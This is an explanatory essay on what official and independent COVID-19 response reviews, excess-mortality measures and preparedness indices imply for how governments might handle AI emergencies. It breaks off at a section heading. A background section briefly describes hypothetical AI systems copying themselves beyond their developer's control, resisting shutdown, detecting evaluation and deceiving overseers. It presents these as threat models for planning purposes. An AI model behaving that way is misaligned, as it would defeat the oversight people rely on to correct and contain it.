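# What COVID-19 response reviews imply for governing AI emergencies

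## Background: COVID-19 reviews and AI emergencies

Since 2020, governments, parliaments, auditors and expert panels have published response reviews, which are official or independent examinations of how a government or international body handled COVID-19. Researchers have also compared countries statistically to see which national characteristics were associated with fewer deaths. Together, these works provide an unusually full record of how institutions behaved when they had to respond to a fast-growing crisis before they understood it.

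Some dangers from artificial intelligence could put officials in a similar position. A company might discover that its new model can do something dangerous, or a model might start to cause harm. Governments might then have days or weeks to act while experts still disagreed about the facts. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) borrowed from pandemic planning, counter-terrorism and cybersecurity because, they argued, experts in those fields also prepare for threats whose nature and timing they cannot know. Which features of institutions helped during COVID-19, when the facts were unclear and delay was harmful, and would the same features matter in an AI emergency?

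### The course of the pandemic

On 31 December 2019, health authorities in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of pneumonia cases, which scientists soon traced to a new coronavirus. China locked Wuhan down on 23 January 2020. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January, when WHO (2020) counted 7,818 confirmed cases, only 82 of them outside China. Italy began a national lockdown on 9 March, and two days later WHO called the outbreak a pandemic. Vaccines reached the public from December 2020, but new variants kept changing the threat. In Australia, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary Report*, the Delta variant led to long lockdowns in 2021, the more transmissible Omicron variant arrived that November, and the national emergency declaration lapsed in April 2022. WHO ended the international emergency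 on 5 May 2023.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

An unchecked epidemic grows in proportion to its own size, because every infected person can infect others. The number of cases then doubles in a roughly constant period, the doubling time. If N0 is the number of cases at the start, T the doubling time and t the time that has passed, the number of cases at time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) uses an example with 974 cases and a doubling time of three days. Over thirty days, the cases double ten times, which multiplies them by 1,024 to about a million. If hand-washing and distancing lengthen the doubling time to eight days, the total after thirty days is about 13,000.

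Hardly anyone guesses this correctly. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele put the problem to 459 students at Swiss universities and asked them not to use calculators. Students who were told that cases were growing by 26% a day gave a median answer of 15,000 cases after a month. Those who were told the same growth rate as a doubling time gave a median of 256,000, about a quarter of the true figure. When the researchers asked instead how long it would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was right. The experiment is weak evidence about official forecasts, because ministers have advisers who can do the sum, but it does suggest that an adviser's wording can affect whether a warning alarms people or leaves them calm.

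The growth of COVID-19 was harder to handle because early estimates of its doubling time were too long. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before strong measures began, whereas most of the early literature had put the figure at five to seven days. A planner who assumed six days would expect cases to multiply by 32 in a month, but at three days they multiply by 1,024.

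The other difficulty was delay in the data. An infected person took about five days to develop symptoms and, in Britain, about five more to reach hospital, where most testing took place in the early weeks. Any new measure therefore took at least nine days to show up in the case numbers. With cases doubling every three days, they could rise eightfold before anyone could tell whether the measure was working. Pellis and colleagues found that after the British government told people with symptoms to stay at home from 13 March 2020, daily confirmed cases kept to their earlier path for nine days and rose about eightfold. A government that waited to see the effect of a mild measure before ordering a stronger one had to accept that growth in the meantime.

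This is also why Pellis and colleagues objected to the attention the press and public gave to the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and no controls are in place. R0 indicates how much transmission a country has to prevent, but not how soon.

### Excess mortality

To ask which countries did better, researchers need a measure of harm that means the same thing everywhere. Reported COVID-19 deaths do not meet that standard. They leave out people who died without a test, and they depend on how each country assigns a cause of death. Most comparisons therefore rely on excess mortality:

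excess deaths = deaths from all causes − deaths expected without the pandemic

Excess deaths are the difference between the number of deaths recorded and the number statisticians expected based on earlier years. According to WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025), they include deaths from the virus itself and indirect deaths, such as those of patients who avoided hospitals or could not get into them. Deaths that the response prevented lower the figure. Lockdowns, for example, reduced road accidents and seasonal flu. A few countries recorded fewer deaths than expected, so their figures are negative.

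The pandemic's death toll depends heavily on the measure used. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) puts excess deaths at 22.1 million for 2020 to 2023, against 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. Excess deaths peaked in 2021 at 10.4 million, which was 17.9% above the expected number of deaths. The gap widened as countries stopped testing, and by 2023 there were about nine additional deaths for every reported one. A country that tested little could look successful if judged by reported deaths.

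Excess mortality also has weaknesses. The expected number of deaths is an estimate, and research groups that calculate it differently reach different totals. Many countries also lack timely and complete death records. WHO predicts deaths in those countries with a statistical model fitted to countries with good data, and it acknowledges that the two groups may differ systematically. Comparisons among countries with complete death records are therefore more reliable than worldwide rankings. The measure also counts only deaths, so a country can score well even if it closed its schools for a year.

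### Kinds of review

Mortality figures can show that one country fared better than another, but not which decisions were responsible. Response reviews examine those decisions. How much a review can establish depends a good deal on who ordered it, who ran it and what evidence they could demand.

The quickest reviews are government self-evaluations, in which public bodies assess their own policies, often during the crisis. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, asked governments for evaluations from the first fifteen months of the pandemic and selected 67 from 18 countries for *First lessons from government evaluations of COVID-19 responses*. Officials who evaluate their own work have easy access to the files, but they also have an interest in a favourable verdict. Of the 67 evaluations, 62 dealt with response and recovery measures such as economic support. Only 28 dealt with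 preparedness and 34 with crisis management, the topics most relevant to other kinds of emergency.

The OECD's collection includes reports by national audit offices, including those of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Auditors work independently of the ministries they examine. They are best at answering questions that documents can settle, such as whether an agency had kept its plan up to date or whether a stockpile held what it was supposed to. They usually leave it to politicians to judge whether the policy was wise.

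Parliamentary committees do take up that question, but politicians appoint, chair and run them, so their members bring party interests to the work. Bardosh, Lacour and colleagues (2025), in *How many democratic countries have conducted COVID-19 public inquiries?*, counted 15 national committee inquiries into COVID-19 and noted that most started early, probably because opposition parties can launch them.

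A public inquiry, which some countries call a royal commission, is a temporary body that a government sets up but does not run. Its members may include judges and outside experts. It usually rests on a statute, such as the United Kingdom's Inquiries Act 2005, which normally gives it the power to obtain evidence from unwilling witnesses. By contrast, the independent inquiry that Australia's government appointed in 2023 relied on voluntary evidence, including testimony from former ministers and 2,201 public submissions. According to The Canberra Times' *Senate committee's calls for COVID-19 royal commission ignored*, a Senate committee called that inquiry "structurally flawed", chiefly because it could not make witnesses attend, obtain records or give legal protection to those who testified. Full statutory inquiries can be slow. Britain's, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, was projected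 to last five and a half years, the longest that Bardosh and colleagues found.

International panels are independent of any one government. The best known, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, published its report in May 2021. Channels TV's *Ten Key Moments in WHO's COVID-19 Response* (2021) drew on that report for a chronology that starts with WHO staff noticing a Wuhan press release. Such a panel can compare countries and examine WHO itself, but it cannot force a state to hand over its documents.

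Most countries never held a national inquiry. Bardosh and colleagues searched 78 democracies for inquiries that began between March 2020 and December 2024, and found 32 in 25 countries. Richer and more democratic countries were more likely to have one. Most inquiries had broad terms of reference, the written instructions that set an inquiry's scope, but few were explicitly instructed to assess whether the government's response had been adequate. The record is therefore most extensive for wealthy, open states that were willing to be examined, and its lessons may apply less well elsewhere.

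### What an AI emergency could be

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to doing so. An AI emergency is an incident that threatens severe harm faster than ordinary procedures can respond. The discovery of a capability that poses the same threat can also be an emergency, even before anyone has been harmed.

Suppose first that a frontier developer, a company that trains some of the most capable AI models, tests a new model and learns that it makes serious cyberattacks easy. With a little guidance, an unskilled person could use it to break into the computer systems of hospitals or power companies. Nobody has done so yet, but software makers need time to fix the flaws the model can find, their customers need time to install the fixes, and a rival may be weeks away from releasing a similar model. A public warning would alert attackers as well as defenders.

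A model might also act outside its developer's authority, for example by copying itself to computers that the developer does not control, or by resisting attempts to shut it down. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 describes two ways to lose control like this. People may stop supervising a system properly because it is too fast or opaque, or because they trust it too much. Or the system may actively undermine supervision, perhaps by hiding what it can do during tests. In October 2025, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, named AI systems that evade human control as a potential future risk. Experts disagreed about when, if ever, systems that actively undermine supervision would become a significant danger.

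Wasil and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which a company's new model speeds up AI research tenfold, and the company uses it to build its successors. Tests suggest that the model can tell when it is being examined and will soon be able to deceive its overseers. It behaves helpfully, but the evaluators doubt that they could detect a lie. The company keeps going because it fears a less careful competitor. Some employees are worried but do not know which official to call. Wasil and colleagues present the scenario's assumptions about AI progress as plausible but do not estimate how likely they are. The scenario shows how a government could miss an emergency that people inside a company had already noticed.

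The third case is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A foreign government or criminal group that stole them could remove the safeguards. The developer could not switch off the stolen copy, and every further copy would make recovery less realistic. Wasil and colleagues warn that a theft could badly weaken a government's ability to respond, so they want strong security in place before developers build sufficiently capable systems.

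### Who would respond

The developer would probably act first in all three cases, since it holds the model, the test results and the computer logs. It can withdraw a model from customers or stop a training run without anyone's permission. It would also bear the commercial cost of doing so.

Governments have set up evaluation agencies to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, partly to avoid depending on what developers tell them. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, tests models and studies ways to keep them under human control. Ministers would need its expertise in a crisis, but testing a model is a different job from commanding a response. A cyber agency would have a clearer operational role in an attack or a theft. Britain's is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the American counterpart is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Ministers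 would have to settle whatever the specialists could not, including whether to warn the public and whether to order a company to stop.

When researchers examined how these bodies would work together, it was still unsettled. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues urged the US government to specify what each department would do, and to staff at least one hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency. In July 2025 RAND, a research organisation the British government had commissioned to study the problem, recommended that governments and developers first agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to detect it. It also advised developers to prepare procedures for raising the alarm and containing a model. The House of Lords Library noted in its briefing that the United Kingdom had no law specific to AI, so a minister facing any of the three cases at that time would have had to rely on general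 powers and the developer's cooperation.

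## What the official and independent COVID-19 reviews concluded

When COVID-19 arrived, governments had public health agencies, pandemic plans and long-standing laws on infectious disease, which is more than they would have in an AI emergency. Nearly all the reviewers still judged their countries unprepared. They disagreed much more about the response, especially about whether governments acted in time and whether lockdowns and vaccine mandates did more good than harm.

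### Britain: four governments that acted late

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, set up the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in May 2021, while he was still leading the response it would examine, according to the Institute for Government's *The UK Covid-19 Inquiry*. He also set its terms of reference, after its chair, Heather Hallett, had consulted the public on a draft and asked for changes. Hallett split the work into ten modules. In the module on political decisions, 166 witnesses gave oral evidence, including former prime ministers, scientists and civil servants, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). The module's report is 800 pages long, and RTÉ's *'Too little, too late'* put the expected cost of the whole inquiry at up to £200 million.

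Hallett's first report, *Module 1 Report*, came out in July 2024 and covered the years before the pandemic. Many people in Britain and abroad had thought the country was one of the best prepared in the world, a belief the report called "dangerously mistaken". Officials had prepared for influenza, the government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and Britain had no testing and contact-tracing system that could expand quickly in a major outbreak.

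The second report, *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, covered decisions by the UK government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Hallett summed up their response as "too little, too late". All four governments knew that the virus could infect up to 80% of the population in a reasonable worst case, and it had become clear that the testing and tracing system could not cope, but they still did not speed up. She described February 2020 as a lost month. She found that by the time they ordered the first national lockdown on 23 March, they had no choice, but only because they had delayed.

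She was harsher about the autumn, calling the repetition of the same failings "inexcusable" because by then scientists understood the virus better, the data had improved and advisers had long predicted a second wave.

Hallett could compare the UK's four governments because they made different choices about the same virus. Scotland's government responded to local outbreaks in autumn 2020 with quick, strict measures. Cases there grew more slowly, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown until the winter. The Welsh government acted late, and from August to December 2020 Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations. The comparison suggests that acting quickly helped, although the nations also differ in health, wealth and how closely people live together.

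Later reports covered particular services. In March 2026 Hallett found that the health systems had come close to collapse (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *We coped, but only just*, 2026). Reports on vaccines and procurement followed in April and July. In October she found that officials had at first treated care homes and other social care as an "afterthought", according to Marsden's *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* (2026). The seventh report, in November, was about testing. Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but too little coordinated laboratory capacity to use it widely, and by March widespread community testing had stopped. The last three reports are due in the first half of 2027, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*.

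### Favourable verdicts in Australia, Norway and Singapore

In 2023, Australia's Labor government asked three outside experts to review the country's COVID-19 response, most of which had taken place under the previous, conservative government. The review covered the federal government but excluded decisions the states had made alone, including many of the lockdowns. The panel read submissions, held 27 roundtables with more than 300 people, and commissioned a survey and focus groups.

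The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary* (2024) concluded that Australia fared well compared with countries that suffered more deaths, overwhelmed hospitals or deeper recessions. The inquiry panel credited early and decisive leadership and the public's willingness to cooperate, but not the country's pandemic plans, which did not cover closing the borders or enforcing quarantine. The panel also criticized the slow purchase and distribution of vaccines, which led to extra lockdowns at an estimated direct cost of 31 billion Australian dollars.

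Norway's government appointed an independent commission in April 2020. In reports published in 2021 and 2022, the commission concluded that the authorities had handled the pandemic well overall and had been right to impose strict measures on 12 March 2020. It also found that the government had been poorly prepared, even though its own risk assessments had ranked a pandemic among the most likely and most damaging national crises.

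The Singapore government's March 2023 white paper on its own response drew on a review by Peter Ho, a former head of the civil service, and was favourable overall. It also listed mistakes: officials had not foreseen how fast the virus would spread through crowded dormitories for migrant workers, had at first advised healthy people not to wear masks, and had not explained clearly how the police might use contact-tracing data.

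Hallett concluded that better preparation would have saved lives, and that may well be true, but poor preparation alone cannot explain why Britain did worse than Australia and Norway. Both countries were also badly prepared, yet they had far fewer deaths per person. Their reviewers credited early decisions, which Hallett found missing in Britain.

### Sweden, the Netherlands and Germany

Sweden relied mainly on advice and never imposed a general lockdown. In June 2020 its government appointed a commission under the former judge Mats Melin. The commission's final report, published in February 2022, endorsed this approach because it had left people more of their freedom. But the commission also found that the government should have taken stronger measures in February and March 2020 and had depended too heavily on its Public Health Agency. It repeated its December 2020 finding that the government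 had failed to protect older people. Researchers still dispute how well Sweden did.

In the Netherlands, the Dutch Safety Board, a permanent independent body that investigates disasters and has legal powers to obtain information, reviewed the response. In the first of its three reports, also in February 2022, the board found that the country's crisis organisation was unsuited to a long national emergency. Officials had focused on hospital beds while the virus spread through nursing homes.

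Germany's infection law required an expert evaluation of the restrictions, and the government and parliament each chose half of the committee. The committee's mid-2022 report gave no overall grade. The experts thought that lockdowns worked best when few people had the virus and that their effect faded as people tired of them. They could not judge many individual measures because Germany had not collected the necessary data. In 2025, parliament set up a broader commission, which is due to report in 2027.

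### The United States: three reviews without a national commission

Congress never created a national commission on COVID-19 like the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Philip Zelikow, who had directed that commission, led the Covid Crisis Group, a private group of 34 experts who hoped to prepare for a new one. Because no commission followed, the group published its findings as a book, *Lessons from the Covid War* (2023). Foundations funded the group, which interviewed almost 300 people but had no power to demand documents. Its members blamed a lack of practical competence in government more than a lack of scientific knowledge. Responsibility was spread across many agencies and states, and nobody had the tools to run a national response.

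The House of Representatives' select subcommittee could subpoena witnesses and documents. In its final report, published in December 2024, the Republican majority condemned lockdowns, mask mandates and vaccine mandates, praised the rapid development of vaccines and concluded that the virus had probably come from a laboratory in Wuhan. Democratic members, who had attended the same hearings, rejected much of this in a separate report.

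The relief act of March 2020 required the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, to report regularly on the pandemic, and by March 2022 the office had made 279 recommendations, according to the OECD's *Policy evaluation in times of crisis* (2022). In January 2022 it added the health department's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of government activities at high risk of failure, because of persistent problems such as unclear roles and incomplete data. Its auditors did not judge whether lockdowns were right.

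### International panels

In May 2020 WHO's member states asked for an impartial evaluation of the global response. WHO's director-general appointed former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark to lead the Independent Panel, and they chose its other members. The panel concluded in May 2021 that the world could have prevented the disaster. It thought WHO could have declared an international emergency about a week earlier, but also that the declaration had little effect because most governments spent February 2020 waiting to see what would happen. Four years later, with far better access to ministers' papers, Hallett's inquiry also concluded that Britain had spent that month waiting.

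The Lancet Commission was an unofficial review convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* and led by the economist Jeffrey Sachs. Its September 2022 report called the death toll a massive global failure. The report criticised WHO for acting too cautiously, including on the airborne spread of the virus, and governments for failing to cooperate. Sachs had disbanded the commission's task force on the origins of the virus over concerns about conflicts of interest.

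### What the early government evaluations agreed on

By May 2021, 31 countries had sent the OECD more than 256 documents, from which it chose 67 evaluations for its synthesis. It kept only published evaluations of COVID-19 policies and excluded simple compliance audits and monitoring reports because they did not explain what had worked and why. Its staff then coded the recurring themes and arrived at 14 main findings.

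Independent bodies carried out many of the government evaluations in the sample. Audit offices conducted 28, while ministries, their agencies and prime ministers' or presidents' offices conducted 14. In Denmark, parliament commissioned a group made up mostly of university professors to examine the first four months.

The evaluators broadly agreed on these points:

- Governments had invested too little in anticipating a pandemic, although most of their risk assessments had included one. French assessments had concentrated on terrorist attacks, and officials had held few pandemic drills.
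- Governments set up crisis committees quickly, but the committees overlapped and it was often unclear who had the final say. Some French ministries sent junior staff who could not commit their departments to anything, or sent nobody at all.
- Scientific advisers improved decisions, though several groups struggled to get data and included too few people with practical experience.
- National officials were slow to pass information to local authorities and front-line staff.
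- Governments gave the public plenty of information, but it was not always timely or consistent.
- Economic support was fast and very large, and its long-term cost needed watching.

These findings are mostly about organisation, and evaluators could check them against records during the crisis. The evaluations provided much less evidence on whether the main restrictions had worked. Of the 67 evaluations, 27 covered lockdowns and similar measures, and 23 of those looked at effects, but the OECD still called for more evidence on the measures' effectiveness. It also found that few evaluators had asked whether policies were proportionate. The period reviewed ended in spring 2021, before the Delta and Omicron variants and before most vaccine mandates.

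### Lockdowns and mandates

Later reviewers had more evidence on restrictions and reached conflicting conclusions. The table includes New Zealand's royal commission, which reported in two phases under different commissioners.

| Review | Overall verdict | Lockdowns and other compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2025 | Too little, too late | Lockdown was right by 23 March 2020; earlier restrictions might have shortened or avoided it |
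| New Zealand, 2024 | Successful, especially at first | Strict early measures saved lives; some vaccine mandates were too broad and lasted too long |
| New Zealand, 2026 | Did well | Decisions were mostly appropriate but adapted too slowly to new variants |
| Australia, 2024 | Fared well despite poor plans | Slow vaccination prolonged restrictions; people who lost work over vaccine rules grew distrustful |
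| Norway, 2021 and 2022 | Handled well despite poor preparation | Strict measures in March 2020 were right |
| Sweden, 2022 | Right approach, late and weak at the start | Voluntary measures were preferable, with stronger steps early on |
| Germany, 2022 | No overall grade | Lockdowns worked best early; data were too poor to judge many measures |
| US House majority, 2024 | Serious failures, but vaccine development succeeded | Lockdowns and mandates did more harm than good |

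Hallett and the House majority conflict partly because they addressed different questions. Hallett asked whether ministers were right to order a lockdown on 23 March 2020, given how far the virus had already spread and what their advisers were telling them. The House majority asked whether lockdowns as a policy had done more good than harm. Someone could consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Hallett wrote that the inquiry did not advocate national lockdowns, and that those of 2020 and 2021 had disrupted childhood, delayed medical diagnoses and damaged mental health. She argued for acting early enough to avoid lockdowns.

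There is also disagreement about the evidence. Hallett rejected the criticism that the March 2020 lockdown was wrong, because she accepted that the growth in infections would otherwise have caused an unacceptable loss of life. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, argue that the presentation of statistics in Britain tended to exaggerate the risk from the virus and understate the risks of the measures against it. If they are right, ministers and the public had a distorted picture, and an inquiry that judges ministers by the advice they received could repeat some of the distortion. Their criticism does not show that a milder policy would have led to fewer deaths.

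The reviewers disagreed less about vaccine mandates, which required vaccination for some jobs or for entry to some places, than the politics would suggest. Even reviewers who supported mandates criticized how governments ended them. New Zealand's first commissioners accepted the case for some mandates but thought the government had applied them too widely and kept them too long. The Australian panel reported lasting anger among people who had lost jobs. The House majority rejected the mandates outright.

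### How reliable the reviews are

Reviewers judge decisions with knowledge of the outcome that the people making them lacked. Hallett acknowledged that ministers initially had to decide without adequate data and said their decisions must be judged in that context. This matters most for January and February 2020, when the facts were changing daily, and much less for the autumn, when ministers had been through one wave and had written warnings of another. A finding that an adviser warned ministers on a certain date and that they did nothing does not depend on hindsight.

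Estimates of what would have happened under different decisions are weaker. In the summary of her second report, Hallett wrote that modelling had "established" that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. The head of the Office for Statistics Regulation objected in a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that this wording overstated the certainty of a model's result. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah conceded on the inquiry's behalf that "established" was too definitive, but he stood by the finding that the lockdown came too late because it rested on all the evidence and not on one model. The full report had used more careful language, but newspapers and politicians mostly quote summaries.

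Terms of reference can also shape a review's verdict by excluding parts of the response. The Danish experts' review covered events only up to April 2020, before any second wave. Australia's panel could praise the national response without having to judge the states' separate decisions on lockdowns and school closures. Findings made under a narrow remit can still be correct, but an "overall" verdict based on them is unreliable.

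The most obvious reasons to distrust a review are that a government assessed itself or that politicians commissioned it, but the evidence that either biased the findings is mixed. Singapore's government judged itself mostly kindly, though it admitted embarrassing errors. The House subcommittee split, as one might expect when politicians judge a politically divisive crisis. Yet the inquiry Johnson set up rebuked him for over-optimism, and Australia's Labor government received a largely favourable report on its opponents' handling of the crisis. Having an independent chair or panel seems to have mattered more than who appointed them.

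Reviewers' verdicts follow death rates closely. New Zealand, Australia and Norway had few deaths and received good reviews, while Britain had many and received a bad one. This is reasonable if good decisions kept deaths low, but a small population or a remote location may also have helped. Reviewers who know their country did well are also likely to look for decisions that explain it. Someone planning for an AI emergency should therefore trust findings that can be checked against documents, such as who had authority or when a warning arrived, more than a review's explanation of why a whole country succeeded.

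### New Zealand's two phases

New Zealand offers an unusual way to check whether a review's political sponsor affects its conclusions, because two governments from opposing sides each commissioned a review. Jacinda Ardern's Labour government, which had run the response, set up the royal commission in December 2022. Tony Blakely, an epidemiologist, chaired it, and John Whitehead, a former head of the Treasury, was the other commissioner when it finished. They met about 1,600 people in nearly 400 meetings, gathered more than 133,000 pages of evidence and made 39 recommendations, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Government releases first Royal Commission Covid-19 report* (2024).

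New Zealand's Royal Commission on COVID-19 reported in November 2024 that the country's early strategy of eliminating the virus had worked. The lockdowns were strict, but New Zealanders spent less time in them than people in many other countries, and at first the economy did relatively well.

By then Labour had lost power. The National Party had promised its coalition partners, Act and New Zealand First, a second phase, with a budget of just over NZ$14 million (Neville 2026, *Covid-19 inquiry makes final findings on spending, mandates and lockdowns*). Some members of the public had complained that the first commissioners neglected important matters, especially vaccine safety. The government appointed three new commissioners under the lawyer Grant Illingworth and told them to examine vaccine safety and approval, vaccine mandates, testing and tracing technology, and the later lockdowns. They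 received more than 31,000 public submissions, heard more than 50 witnesses in public and interviewed nearly 30 senior decision-makers and officials.

*Whītiki Aotearoa* (NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, 2026) concluded that New Zealand "did well" and that its decisions were on the whole "considered and appropriate". It also found faults. The government adapted too slowly to more transmissible variants and made some decisions without enough data or without important checks. It also kept the Auckland-Northland boundary closed over Christmas 2021 after being advised that it could reopen, according to 1News' *Final Covid verdict* (2026). A psychologist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two* said that anyone hoping for an exposé of corruption and incompetence would be disappointed.

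The agreement is good evidence that the first verdict was not a favour to the government that had commissioned it. The second review's sponsors included parties that had campaigned against parts of the response, and its commissioners had evidence that the first commissioners had lacked. The agreement is weaker evidence that the original strategy was right. The second review covered more subjects, but only for the period from February 2021 to October 2022, so Illingworth's team relied on the first commissioners' work for the first lockdown and the decision to attempt elimination. They also knew, as the first commissioners had, how few people had died. McKay reports in *'One of the best pandemic responses in the world'* that they considered the low death rate the best measure of the country's success.

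## Which national characteristics predicted better COVID-19 outcomes

A review of one country can rarely separate good decisions from good luck, such as a remote location or a young population. Researchers have tried to do so by comparing many countries statistically. They choose a measure of harm, adjust it for conditions that governments could not control, and look for national characteristics associated with less harm. Many started with preparedness, because two sets of preparedness scores already existed when the pandemic began.

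The better known preparedness index is the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published in October 2019. It covers 195 countries and, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, has 140 questions in six categories: prevention, early detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which covers political and social conditions such as government effectiveness. Assessors answer the questions from public sources and score each country out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9 (Goldschmidt, 2022, *The Global Health Security Index*). Britain's rank helps explain the belief that it was ready, which Hallett later called mistaken.

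The other set of scores comes from WHO's Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment that more than 100 countries have undergone. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found a correlation of 0.82 between the two sets, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. But neither set predicted deaths in the first months of the pandemic. Countries with higher scores tended, if anything, to have more deaths.

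### The 177-country study

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), published in *The Lancet*, is the most cited test of these scores. It compared infections per person and the infection-fatality ratio (the share of infected people who died) across 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. Infections per person show how well a country stopped the virus spreading, while the infection-fatality ratio depends more on treatment and on who caught the virus. Both measures came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, which estimated true infections from deaths, hospital admissions, reported cases and antibody surveys.

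The raw figures varied widely. In Portugal an estimated 16.6 of every 1,000 infected people died, compared with 0.5 in Singapore. Much of this variation had nothing to do with policy, so the researchers standardised the figures first. They estimated how infection rates varied with season, altitude, population density, national income and likely past exposure to related viruses, then calculated what each country's rate would have been if all these factors had been at the world average. They adjusted the fatality ratio for age, and then for income, body weight, smoking, air pollution and several other health risks. Age alone accounted for 46.7% of the differences in fatality.

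The team then tested 28 national characteristics against the standardised figures, one at a time. With that many tests, one or two results would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance, so the team used a much stricter threshold of about 0.2%. The GHS Index, the Joint External Evaluation and their components had no meaningful association with either outcome, and neither did hospital beds or health spending. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all had low preparedness scores but also had low infection and fatality rates after adjustment.

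Bollyky and colleagues thought the preparedness scores completely failed to predict outcomes because they missed the effects of poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. For example, a laboratory network raises a country's score even if its president ignores the people who run it. They also pointed out that the scores were designed to show countries where their gaps were, not to forecast deaths.

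Trust was a better predictor of infection rates, which were lower in countries where more people trusted the government or said that most people can be trusted. Infected people in those countries were no less likely to die. If the association is causal, raising trust in every country to at least Denmark's level, about the 75th percentile, would have reduced global infections by an estimated 12.9% for trust in government (uncertainty range 5.7% to 17.8%) and 40.3% for trust between people (24.3% to 51.4%). Less corruption was also associated with fewer infections, though the association was smaller.

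Trust could plausibly have improved outcomes, since people who trust the authorities and one another are more likely to follow advice that only works if others follow it too. Among richer countries, those with more trust and less corruption vaccinated more of their people. But the 40.3% figure is not a reliable estimate of what a trust-building campaign would achieve. Low trust between people is closely correlated with inequality and corruption, and because the team tested each characteristic separately, it could not tell which of them mattered. Some of the trust surveys also took place as late as 2021, by which time a country's experience of the pandemic could have changed the answers. Trust in science had no significant association with either outcome.

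Even with both kinds of trust included, 60.6% of the variation in infections remained unexplained. Government actions, chance, and errors in the estimates could account for much of it.

### What researchers counted, and when

Some of the disagreement about preparedness comes from the choice of outcome. Goldschmidt correlated the GHS scores of 20 European countries (Britain and the larger members of the European Union) with their reported COVID-19 deaths per person at four dates. In July 2020 the correlation was +0.52, so countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person. The correlation had disappeared by the end of that year. It was −0.55 by July 2021 and −0.71 by the end of 2021.

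Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020 and among the five with the highest a year later, although the countries' scores had not changed. Researchers who published in the summer of 2020 had partly measured where the virus arrived first. Goldschmidt thought they had judged too early.

Age misled them too. Well-prepared countries are mostly rich, and rich countries have more old people, who were far more likely to die. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for this across 183 countries with a comparative mortality ratio:

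ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected at American age-specific rates

A country's expected deaths are the American COVID-19 death rate in each age group multiplied by the number of people of that age in the country, added up across all age groups. A country with 10,000 excess deaths and 5,000 expected deaths has a ratio of 2. The correlation between GHS scores and excess mortality was +0.11, close to zero, before this correction and −0.39 after it.

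Uncounted deaths also distort comparisons between countries. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimated that high-income countries had reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. A 10% higher GHS score was associated with a death count about 11% more complete, so a well-prepared country could look worse because it counted more of its deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) similarly attributed most of the apparent harm from preparedness across 85 countries to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

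Excess mortality data do not settle whether better-prepared countries had fewer deaths, because research groups' estimates differ. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found an association between preparedness and lower excess mortality using IHME's estimates, but not when they repeated the analysis with estimates from WHO and *The Economist*. They attributed the difference to those models' heavier reliance on reported deaths. They may be right, but the association is not secure if it depends on which estimates are used. The study also had authors from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, according to the GHS Index website, so an organisation that makes the index helped to validate it.

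*The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of the index, 12 of which looked at mortality. Higher scores were associated with higher mortality in seven studies and lower mortality in three, while three found no significant association. (One study is counted twice because it found both directions at different dates.) Counting studies is a poor way to settle the question, since several of the older ones made the mistakes described above. The better-measured studies give little reason to think that preparedness worsened outcomes. It is harder to say whether preparedness improved them, because prepared countries are also rich.

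### Preparedness or wealth

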